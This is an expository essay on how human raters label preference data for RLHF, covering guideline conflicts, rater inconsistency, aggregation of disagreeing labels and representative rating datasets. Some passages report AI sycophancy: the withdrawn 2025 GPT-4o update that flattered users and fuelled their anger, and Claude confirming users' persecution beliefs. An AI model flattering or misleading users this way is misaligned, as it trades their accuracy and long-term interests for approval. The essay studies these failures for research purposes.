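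Like a precedent, a label can influence later cases. The reward model learns from it, so it can affect how the system answers similar questions in millions of conversations, but later raters cannot read it or argue against it. A single judge can send someone to prison, but one label is usually a tiny part of the data, so a habit that many raters share matters much more than one rater's mistake.

Buyl and colleagues object to the low priority of free speech, arguing that it is a fundamental right and should take precedence over operational rules such as "be helpful". This probably takes the legal comparison too far, because a rater who prefers the politer of two replies isn't preventing anyone from speaking. Their principle also requires the chatbot to protect free speech even when faced with harmful or offensive content, so other principles will often override it in data collected to avoid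 harm.

### Adding more rules

Buyl and colleagues explain that adding a principle to fill a gap may settle pairs where the existing principles favour neither response, but it may also conflict with those principles. Narrower principles conflict less often but apply to fewer pairs. Long guidelines are also harder to use. Röttger and colleagues note that raters need training to apply them, time to look things up for each item, and a well-designed screen for doing so.

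Detailed guidelines don't guarantee agreement either. Zhang and colleagues gave three language models the complete Model Spec and had them judge whether each of 5,000 answers complied with it. Their agreement was only moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.42). In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model supplied one. o3 accepted the answer because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it on the grounds that leaving out established theories was inaccurate. The spec requires factual accuracy but doesn't make clear whether a deliberate omission violates that requirement. Human raters might agree more or less than these models did. Agreement is probably higher on everyday questions, because the requests in this study were designed to force difficult trade-offs.

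Extra detail in guidelines can make raters agree on the wrong answer. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested a rubric that language models used to decide which rules an automatic checker could verify. The researchers added a decision procedure, rules for borderline cases and worked examples. On regulatory text, the models then agreed more with each other but moved away from the correct answer. On 73 rules for AI agents, the models disagreed on 33 per cent of the rules both before and after the change, although about half of the disputed rules were different.

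An easier approach is to keep the rules as they are and tell everyone how to read them. He et al. took the five rules their models had disagreed about most and tested 12 instructions based on how courts interpret laws. One instruction was to read a rule narrowly, by its wording, and another was to read it broadly, by its purpose. For all five rules, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no such instruction. Almost any instruction reduced disagreement about some rules, but only a few instructions helped with others. The choice of instruction also affects what a rule covers, since a narrow reading of "harm" may exclude hurt feelings. A developer that wants raters to act as delegates should make that choice openly instead of treating it as a technical detail.

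Developers can also look for faults in their rules before hiring anyone. Zhang and colleagues compared requests that OpenAI's models answered very differently with requests they answered similarly. All five models failed the compliance check on 9.7 per cent of the first group and 0.7 per cent of the second. When five varied answers all fail, the spec may leave no acceptable way to respond, so these requests are a good place to look for contradictions.

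### Recording which guideline a rater used

Raters can also say which guideline they applied. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) tested this on sentences from news articles, which raters normally label as subjective or objective using 12 guidelines. Two people labelled the sentences this way. Two others only picked the guidelines that applied to each sentence, without knowing which label each guideline led to, and the researchers then converted those choices into labels.

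Each pair of raters worked through 200 sentences. The usual method took about 60 minutes per 100 sentences, and the new one took about 150. Only two people used each method, so some of that difference may be due to the individuals.

Agreement on the final labels was slightly lower with the new method. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.46 and 0.58 in the two batches of 100, compared with 0.54 and 0.62 for the usual method. Agreement on which guideline applied was much lower, at 0.29 and 0.39. The two raters chose different guidelines for 115 sentences, but 66 of these still received the same label. Ordinary inter-rater agreement would count all 66 as agreement, even though the raters had different reasons. When the raters discussed their disagreements, they usually adopted one person's choice (72 cases), but in 25 cases they settled on a guideline that neither had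 picked.

The raters who used the usual method said they relied more on their own criteria as the work went on, and consulted the guidelines mainly for hard sentences. Ruggeri and colleagues point out that these raters may simply have absorbed the guidelines during training. The labels can't show whether the raters were applying their own criteria or guidelines they had absorbed.

Policy is also easier to change when raters record what a text contains. Suppose they have marked every wedding toast that contains a joke about divorce. If the developer later decides to allow such jokes, it can update the labels without asking anyone to reread the toasts. This works only if the new policy uses distinctions raters have already recorded.

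The method would be harder to use for preference pairs. Ruggeri and colleagues hid the labels because a rater who knows them may choose a label first and then look for a guideline to justify it. With two chatbot answers on the screen, raters can easily guess which one a guideline favours. The method also doesn't fill gaps in the guidelines, though an option for "no guideline applies" would show the developer where they are.

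### Escalating hard cases and asking for reasons

Raters could send hard cases to someone with the authority to decide them. Buyl and colleagues call for human review but don't test it. The workload would depend mainly on how many cases count as hard. If principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of Anthropic's roughly 162,000 comparisons, and raters escalated all of these, someone would have to review about 24,000 to 32,000 pairs, which would take 800 to 1,100 hours at two minutes each. Raters would also have to recognise the hard cases, and a rater who thinks that accuracy obviously matters more than anxiety may not notice a conflict.

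Escalation also replaces the rater's judgement with the reviewer's. A developer wants this if its raters are delegates and the dispute is about the developer's own policy. But if it hired pharmacists for their knowledge, it should send their disputes to a more experienced pharmacist rather than to the person who wrote the guidelines.

Sometimes a rater shouldn't pick a winner, because forcing a single verdict on a pair that the guidelines leave open can hide useful information. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) argues that ambiguous criteria can leave an item with several correct ratings. The usual ways of checking AI judges against human raters ignore this, and the paper found that they selected a judge that performed 34 per cent worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several correct ratings.

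Buyl and colleagues also want datasets to record the reasons for discretionary choices. A written reason can give detail that a guideline number can't, for example that a rater chose the gentle answer because the alarming one might stop people from seeking help. But writing takes time, and raters may invent a reason afterwards for a choice they made on instinct. A developer could reduce the time needed by asking for reasons on a random sample of labels. If a reason takes a minute to write, asking for one on one label in twenty adds an average of three seconds per label. If raters find out that a label needs a reason only after they have chosen it, they will have some incentive to think about every label.

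## How well ratings capture what raters prefer

A developer can avoid gaps and conflicts in its guidelines by asking raters which answer they prefer. But this assumes that raters have preferences stable enough to report. Using their ratings to serve the developer's users also assumes that people mostly like what is good for them. Survey researchers have doubted the first assumption since the 1960s, and a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 gives some reason to doubt the second.

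### People who answer without an opinion

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, people's answers to the same survey question months apart were almost unrelated. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists later found that people often work out a preference only when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind. Their choices can change when a "90% survival rate" is described as a "10% mortality rate", which means the same thing.

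In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one AI answer is clearly better. They are more worried about ratings on contested matters such as harm, political neutrality and emotional support, where a developer has most reason to want human opinions.

They also describe how raters can interpret the same question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another supportive, and a third easy to act on. Asking the same question twice can't reveal this, because each rater can be consistent in their own interpretation.

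### Two tests of consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues first looked at PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100. They searched for cases where a rater had scored the same model's identical answer to the same prompt on different occasions and the scores were at least 15 points apart. They found 44, with an average gap of 35 points, and sorted them by likely cause.

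| Likely cause | Cases | Example | One rater's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Preference made up on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Confusion or carelessness | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

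All 44 cases were inconsistent by design, so they don't show how common inconsistency is. An appendix reports a rate of about 55 per cent for PRISM, but it matches pairs by prompt alone. The rate therefore seems to count raters as inconsistent when they gave different scores to different answers, as raters are supposed to do.

The sorting also relied on the researchers' judgement. They usually decided that a rater had no real preference when they couldn't think of any reason to care about the answer. This helps explain why every inconsistent rating of a greeting ended up in that category.

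The second dataset came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of seven pairs of similar requests. They judged three of the pairs to be the same in meaning. Raters scored the two requests in those pairs more than 30 points apart in 16.7 per cent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded version.

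In the other four pairs, the researchers thought one request was more harmful than the other. In 7.9 per cent of cases, raters scored the milder request as more harmful by over 15 points.

Some of these raters may have noticed real differences. One reactor request is about ignoring alarms, while the other is about maximising power output. Raters scored the first about 15 points higher on average, which suggests that many thought it sounded more like sabotage. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and a second researcher might have excluded this one. When the paired questions were about where Goldman Sachs executives had studied, only 5 per cent of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart.

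The researchers also surveyed 15 people, two of whom (about 13 per cent) gave inconsistent scores to requests with the same meaning.

### Dropping the inconsistent raters

According to the paper's abstract, filtering out highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of requests and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. The paper's detailed results support smaller effects.

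To decide who was inconsistent, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (average variance of equally many scores drawn at random from all of the rater's scores)

A ratio well below 1 means the rater gave similar scores to requests on the same theme. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores within a theme varied about as much as their scores in general, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

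The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. If a developer dropped the less consistent half, the overall average would rise by about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

Li and colleagues simulated verdicts by repeatedly drawing five raters for each request and taking the majority's view. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters reversed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. Seventeen of 150 requests is 11.3 per cent, and the researchers don't explain how they arrived at 18.6 per cent. That figure may combine the reversals from both halves, since 28 of 150 is 18.7 per cent, or the simulation may have covered fewer requests. The researchers also deliberately chose many borderline requests, which made verdicts easier to reverse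 than in a more ordinary dataset.

It is also unclear whether the filter removes noise. Suppose two people rate five requests about self-harm, ranging from a worried parent's question to a request for instructions. One scores all five at 90. The other scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and separates mild from severe requests just as sharply on every other theme. The first person's ratio is 0 and the second's is about 1, so the filter would keep the first and might drop the second, even though the second seems to have read the requests more carefully.

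Raters with higher ratios also tended to give lower harm scores (a correlation of −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable raters make the average rating more permissive. But permissive raters may make more distinctions within a theme, and the filter would then remove a point of view. Li and colleagues had told raters to rely on their own values and judgement, so leniency wasn't a mistake.

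The filter probably wouldn't exclude a particular demographic group. Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower harm scores, but personal traits explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues found that these traits hardly predicted inconsistency either. They leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

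A fairer test, which Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend, would show raters some of the same items again. It compares each rater's answers to the same item, so it doesn't penalise anyone for distinguishing mild cases from severe ones. In their example, repeating 5 per cent of the items adds $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project.

### Changing one's mind

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on a serious question in *Moral Change or Noise?*. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose who in each pair should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life a transplant would give them, how long they had waited and how many children depended on them. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them.

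The researchers analysed the 404 participants who completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check. On average, participants departed from their usual choice about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often on pairs they seemed to find harder. A developer that dropped everyone who wavered would therefore lose people partly because the pairs were difficult.

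Some participants seemed to change their minds at random, while others considered fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow changes that come from reflection but not those that come from tiredness or lapses of attention. This is sensible but hard to apply, because choices alone don't show why someone changed. A person who stops considering a patient's criminal record may have decided that it is irrelevant, or may just want to finish the survey.

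Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and people didn't notice 91 per cent of the swaps. This suggests that many of the preferences were weak or easily forgotten, but it doesn't show that people had chosen at random. Someone can have a good reason for choosing one of two unfamiliar texts and later forget which one they chose.

Working conditions might also affect ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters' preferences may shift under sustained stress or distress, and propose a way to audit data for such shifts. This is still a hypothesis, but worth testing on raters who read disturbing material all day.

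Random answers do relatively little harm to a reward model. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer the warm answer to the panicking speaker, and the other 30 have no preference and pick at random. About 85 labels will favour the warm answer, and the best fit will put its reward about 1.7 above the blunt one's. The developer will wrongly conclude that 15 per cent of people prefer bluntness, but the model will still score the more popular answer higher. Errors that most raters share are worse, because collecting more labels only reinforces them.

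### Liking an answer that does harm

One such error is to reward flattery. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's in Charge?*, citing research from 2023, that human feedback can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to put agreement or flattery above accuracy. Raters can also reward confident mistakes. Anthropic's early raters, for instance, often preferred replies with dead web links, because such replies look well sourced to anyone who doesn't click the links.

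Length may mislead raters in a similar way. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that people under time pressure may rely on superficial features, and length is one of the easiest to see. Replacing human raters with AI judges wouldn't necessarily help, since researchers have found that AI judges are also biased towards long answers.

Sharma and colleagues studied whether users approve of answers that may be bad for them. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", which a conversation has if it could give users false beliefs or if users hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were being persecuted. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one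 conversation in a thousand.

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The researchers suggest that training on short-term preferences may therefore work against users' long-term interests, but they add that people may really want to defer to an AI.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from users who sent messages drafted by Claude and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". They had acted against their interests by their own standards, so nobody else had to decide what was good for them.

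### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI learned on a much larger scale that approval can be misleading. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem.

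User feedback was therefore only part of the cause. The update also changed how the model used its memory of users and gave it more recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report testing the same update without the thumbs-up signal, so outsiders can't tell how much the signal contributed.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. A small group of users had tried it and seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company sided with the users and released the update, which it later said was "the wrong call". In Burke's terms, it had followed its users' opinion when its testers had a better sense of the users' interest.

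But OpenAI's own judgement wasn't reliable either. Its published rules already discouraged sycophancy, yet its release process included no test for it, and the results of the tests it did run mostly looked good. Feedback from users, which had helped to cause the problem, also helped OpenAI to recognise it within two days of the release.

### What raters believe about the model

People's beliefs about an AI agent's abilities also affect which behaviour they prefer. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a study in which this effect was significant and simple interventions could change people's beliefs.

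Chatbot ratings could show a similar effect. Suppose one answer calculates a dose of medicine and another tells the user to ask a pharmacist. A rater who thinks the model is good at arithmetic may prefer the first, while a rater who has seen it make mistakes may prefer the second, even if they agree completely about what matters to a patient.

In Dandekar's simulations, having raters assume that the model will always act perfectly often led to worse results, and the theory suggests that training works better when raters' beliefs are closer to a certain ideal set of beliefs. So rather than tell raters to assume perfection, a developer could tell them how often the model gets doses wrong before asking which answer they prefer. This would correct a factual belief without telling them how cautious to be.

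### Asking better questions

Burke would probably have thought these findings supported trustees, since he believed that people's opinions can differ from their interests. If users reward flattery, a developer could ask raters which answer is good for the user instead of which one they like. But guideline writers make mistakes too, as OpenAI may have done when it told InstructGPT's raters to reward humility.

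A developer can partly avoid choosing between users' present opinions and its own view of their interests by asking users again later. The anxious speaker may prefer the warm answer the night before the presentation, but think the next day that more practice would have helped. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But many users won't reply when asked again, and a presentation can go badly for reasons unrelated to the advice. Someone a chatbot has convinced of a conspiracy theory may also still be satisfied a month later.

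Some inconsistency comes from how the question is asked, and the developer can fix that without replacing anyone's judgement. A 100-point scale makes little sense for a reply to "Hello", and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking only whether such replies are acceptable. They also recommend letting raters say they are unsure, and asking about different qualities separately. If asked about each quality separately, the rater who gave the neutral reply about Kanye West 87 and then 54 might have said both times that it was balanced but evasive. Someone would then have to decide how much evasiveness matters, and if the developer does, it takes over part of the rater's judgement.

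Giving raters more information or time to think also leaves the final choice with them, and it answers Burke's complaint that voters who instruct their representatives decide before hearing the arguments. Ghafouri and colleagues think deliberation may help people with real but unsettled views to form firmer ones. Simply repeating the question may not have this effect, since some of Keswani's participants considered fewer factors as they went on.

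Developers can also steer raters by choosing what information to show them. A developer that wants blunt answers could show raters only the evidence that rehearsal helps nervous speakers. Such steering would be easier to detect if developers recorded each rater's choice before and after they see the evidence, and published the evidence with the labels. If a rater switches to the reply without sources after learning that the other reply's links are dead, the first choice probably depended on a mistake. The developer learns something about a rater's taste if the rater still prefers the blunt answer after reading that most anxious people find it upsetting.

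## How ratings are combined and what happens to minority views

When raters disagree about a pair of answers, what the developer asked them to do determines whether it should keep all their labels or only the majority's choice.

Under prescriptive annotation, if two raters disagree about a clear rule, at least one has made a mistake. If each rater misreads the rule 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority of three raters is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time and the majority of five 0.9 per cent. Most of the labels that the developer discards by taking the majority are therefore mistakes.

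Under descriptive annotation, a rater who thinks the panicking speaker should get the blunt answer is not mistaken just because most people prefer the warm one. The developer paid to find out what people like, and keeping only the majority label discards some of that information.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that whether developers should keep raters' disagreement depends on the type of question. Some questions have an observable answer, such as how often a name appears in a document, and disagreement about them is noise. Answers to others, such as whether a sentence is sexist, depend on people's backgrounds and beliefs, and developers should keep the disagreement unless it comes from tiredness or unclear instructions. A third type, such as what an ambiguous image shows, falls in between because guidelines can define the question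 fairly well but still leave room for reasonable disagreement.

In one cautionary story, researchers at UCLA sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers aimed so hard for agreement between coders that the coders agreed to put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have thought right.

Whether disagreement between raters counts as error depends on what the developer wants from them, as well as on the type of question. "Is this sexist?" can have many honest answers if the developer wants raters' own views, but it has one intended answer if they are meant to apply a detailed policy. Kraus and Kroll are mainly concerned with systems whose users need to agree with the decisions, whereas a company that enforces a published rule may have good reason to treat the same disagreement as error.

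### A 70/30 split

Suppose again that 70 of 100 people always choose the warm answer and 30 always choose the blunt one. If all 100 rate the pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the label is "warm", just as it would be if everyone had agreed. A soft label records the 70/30 split and gives the warm answer the same lead in reward as before, ln(0.7/0.3) or about 0.85.

Developers rarely pay 100 people to rate one item. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual number at three to five. With so few raters, most of those drawn for an item will sometimes hold the minority view by chance. The table shows how often this happens if a developer has many pairs like this one and draws new raters at random for each. The last column gives the reward gap in favour of the warm answer if the developer trains on the majority labels.

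| Raters per item | Items on which the minority view wins | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 21.6% | 1.29 |
| 5 | 16.3% | 1.64 |
| 11 | 7.8% | 2.47 |
| 25 | 1.7% | 4.03 |

Adding raters per item makes the majority label more likely to match what most people prefer, but the labels then reflect the size of that majority less accurately. A developer that pays for more raters to improve quality therefore preserves less of the minority's view. With only three or five raters, the minority sometimes wins the vote by chance, but this gives it little protection because those wins fall on random items rather than the ones it cares about most.

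Soft labels do not guarantee that the minority gets what it wants. A system that always gives the answer with the higher reward will give everyone the warm one, whether the gap is 0.85 or 4.03. In practice, the outcome also depends on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, give the standard formula that links rewards to the trained system's behaviour. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, the formula implies:

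odds of warm over blunt = exp(reward gap / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, a gap of 0.85 gives odds of 7 to 3, so the system gives the blunt answer 30 per cent of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds are about 4,800 to 1.

Answering in proportion to the public's preferences isn't clearly better than following the majority. If 70 per cent of users prefer warm answers and 30 per cent prefer blunt ones, a system that is always warm gives users the tone they prefer 70 per cent of the time. One that chooses between the tones at random in a 70/30 ratio does so 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Users who prefer bluntness do better with the random system, but it still gives them warm answers 70 per cent of the time. A soft label, which records how raters were split, is more useful if the developer acts on the disagreement, for example by having the system ask users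 which tone they want.

### Rules that side with the minority

Guidelines can reverse the result. Suppose the developer decides that anxious speakers need practical advice more than sympathy, and writes a rule that leads 90 per cent of raters to choose the blunt answer. The best fit then gives the blunt answer a reward ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than the warm one's, although only 30 per cent of people prefer it. If 90 per cent of raters instead followed a rule favouring warmth, the warm answer's reward would be about 2.2 higher, a much larger gap than the public's preferences support.

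Rules can therefore protect a minority or silence it, depending on who writes them. If only members of a small ethnic group recognise a word as an insult, and raters vote without guidance, the other raters will almost always outvote them. A guideline that explains the insult lets every rater use the group's knowledge. But if the guideline classes the word as harmless banter, the members' labels count as errors, and a developer that checks raters against gold labels may then dismiss the raters who understood the word best.

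Aroyo and colleagues compared how in-house experts, who also write guidelines for raters, and a large, varied group of raters labelled 350 chatbot conversations as safe or unsafe. The experts disagreed with the raters' majority on 34 per cent of the conversations. In 30 per cent, the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe"; in 4 per cent, it was the reverse. A developer that followed the experts would often side with the minority of raters who had seen a danger. But the comparison doesn't show whether the experts' caution protected the people whom the conversations might harm or mainly the company.

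### What broad samples show

Three public datasets show more directly how much people differ. DICES is the source of those 350 conversations. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents the chatbot scores that Ghafouri and colleagues later searched for inconsistent ratings. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a larger dataset from Meta.

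| | PRISM | DICES | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 173 in the US and India for 990 conversations; 123 in the US for another 350 | 3,603 in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Sampling | Online workers, matched to the census in the UK and US only | The US group of 123 aimed for equal numbers by age group and ethnicity | Paid raters, with 2,215 balanced by age, gender and ethnicity |
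| Question | How good is this answer, from "Terrible" to "Perfect"? | Is this conversation harmful, biased, misleading, political or against policy? | Which of these four answers do you prefer? |
| Raters per item | 1 | 60–70, or 123 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

PRISM is the most clearly descriptive of the three. Its raters received no guidelines on what makes a good answer, and they chose their own topics, though the researchers steered some conversations towards values or controversial subjects. DICES is more mixed. Its raters judged whether a reply could cause serious harm, which leaves room for personal judgement, but they also judged whether the chatbot had broken a policy against promoting brands or celebrities, where disagreement is closer to error.

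The samples also represent different populations. The DICES researchers wanted enough people in each group to compare groups, so Asian raters made up about a fifth of the final US pool, far more than their share of the US population. A majority vote in that pool therefore doesn't estimate what the US public thinks. PRISM's two matched samples have about 300 people each. *PRISM-X*, a 2026 study of personalised models that uses the same data, notes that matching was feasible only in the two countries those samples cover. PRISM as a whole leans towards white, Western and educated people.

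Kirk and colleagues found that preferences in PRISM still differed when people asked the same question. Seven religious and seven non-religious people, for instance, typed some version of "Does God exist?" The researchers also ranked 21 language models by the scores people gave them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, while a small model from Mistral ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa. Such shifts are partly due to chance, as the top ten models were almost tied when the researchers drew 100 people at random.

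The DICES raters also disagreed a lot, but it is harder to say which groups disagreed most because the ranking depends on the measure. Latino raters agreed with each other the most of any ethnic group on a chance-corrected measure, while white raters agreed most when agreement was measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer.

In another experiment, Kirk and colleagues simulated letting a few people pick one model for everybody. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people, found the model that each group rated highest, and checked how well other people liked it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. The US sample as a whole also tended to like the model picked by 100 US men less than the one picked by 100 people drawn from the full sample.

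Groups of 100 white people seemed to pick slightly better models for the US sample as a whole than representative groups of the same size did, but their choices left non-white people worse off. A developer that looked only at average satisfaction would have concluded that it was better to ask the all-white groups.

No model won a majority. When the most popular model in the US sample appeared beside three others, people chose it at most 45 per cent of the time, well above the 25 per cent expected by chance.

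### Answers that nobody offered

Combining ratings fairly cannot help people whose preferred answer is never shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular reminder that healing takes time. If a model writes four secular replies, a religious rater can only choose the least disappointing one. The earlier review by Kirk and colleagues found that most projects did not let raters reject all the answers.

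To find out how common this problem is, Meta's researchers had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four answers. Three of these reflected different values, such as traditional versus secular, or economic and physical security versus self-expression. The fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama model.

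People's preferences varied widely in every country, but the answers of 21 leading language models did not. The models' English answers to the same prompts were nearly all secular and self-expressive, and matched the preferences of only 41 per cent of people. This figure may be too low because it leaves out the times when people chose Llama's default answer.

Making a model's word choices more random did not reliably help. Asking one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values" worked better. It raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15 to 60 per cent, and with at least one security-minded answer from 30 to 53 per cent. The researchers used this method to write most of the opening answers for Community Alignment.

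They also tested whether a system could learn each set of values from such data. An AI judge chose the answer that best fitted a given value, and the researchers trained models on its choices. Models trained on the usual answers fitted the value little better than the originals, while those trained on the more varied answers beat the originals in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. The same judge also scored the results, so the experiment shows that varied answers make a preference easier to learn, but not how much real users would like the resulting systems.

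### Why raters disagree about chatbot answers

Most disagreement in ordinary preference data is more about length and layout than about faith or politics. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets that keep each rater's label. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters. They counted a pair as divergent if raters preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2.

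They then sorted samples of these pairs by hand. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
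| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Refusing for safety | 16% | 0% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

People who like short answers are a different kind of minority from a religious or ethnic one, because the same person may want a short answer about necklaces and a long one about quantum mechanics. Choosing raters to match the census would do little for them, but a button for a shorter answer might solve the problem. A developer can also set rules for layout without overriding anyone's deepest convictions. Disagreements about refusals are harder to settle, because they may reflect disagreement about what is harmful.

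Standard reward models hide these splits between raters. On HelpSteer2, where raters score each answer from 1 to 5, one model put the preferred answer 1.57 points above the other when raters agreed. When raters had strong preferences in opposite directions, the gap was still 1.34 points. Even when standard models were trained on every rater's label instead of the majority's choice, the size of the gap distinguished divided pairs from agreed ones no better than chance.

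This result differs from the 70/30 example, where keeping all the labels gives a smaller gap. In that example, the reward model has already been trained on people's votes for the pair. In these tests, it had to predict rewards for pairs it had not been trained on, and it had learned to predict which answer would win but not when people would be divided.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained a model that predicts both an average reward and how widely people's opinions spread around it. If half of raters give an answer 1 and half give it 5, the average is 3, the same as if everyone gave it 3, but the spread is much larger. The new model predicted raters' preferences about as well as a standard one. It was better at spotting pairs of answers that divided raters, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.46 for a standard model trained on majority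 labels. It would still miss many of these pairs.

AI judges have a similar weakness. On MultiPref, a judge named a winner about as often when raters were divided (74 per cent of pairs) as when they agreed (73 per cent). When raters disagreed about whether the system should comply or refuse, the judge usually favoured the answer that complied. If a developer's policy is to refuse whenever a sizeable minority sees a danger, its system would therefore get poor scores for following that policy.

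### Choosing whose votes count

A majority vote gives the largest group control without anybody having to defend that choice. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) propose that developers choose openly whose views count. They used a dataset in which five people had rated each of about 107,600 social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 raters had also given details such as their gender, ethnicity and politics. The researchers trained a model to predict how each rater would score a new comment.

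A developer then describes who should fill each seat on a jury, usually of twelve. For a comment about women's rights, they might reserve four seats for women. The program draws matching raters at random, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median result, along with how often juries disagreed.

In a test, 18 moderators of online communities designed juries to judge whether comments were toxic. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people that the original dataset would have given them. Using these juries changed the verdict on 14 per cent of comments.

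The method needs raters who report their own views, because if they all applied one set of guidelines, it would hardly matter who sat on the jury. The raters resemble the groups they stand for, as in Pitkin's descriptive representation, but whoever allocates the seats is a trustee who judges which people the community should listen to. For example, if nervous speakers tend to prefer blunt advice and a developer gave them eight of the twelve seats, the blunt answer would probably win even though most of the public prefers the warm one.

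Calling this a jury makes it sound more independent than it is, because the developer chooses the seats and the "jurors" never see the comment. Gordon and colleagues predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model. They count a rating of 1 or more as toxic, so an error of that size can change a juror's verdict, though some errors cancel out across a jury. The main advantage of the method is that a list of seats is easy to publish and criticise, whereas few people notice whom a majority vote leaves out.

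### Protecting the worst-served group

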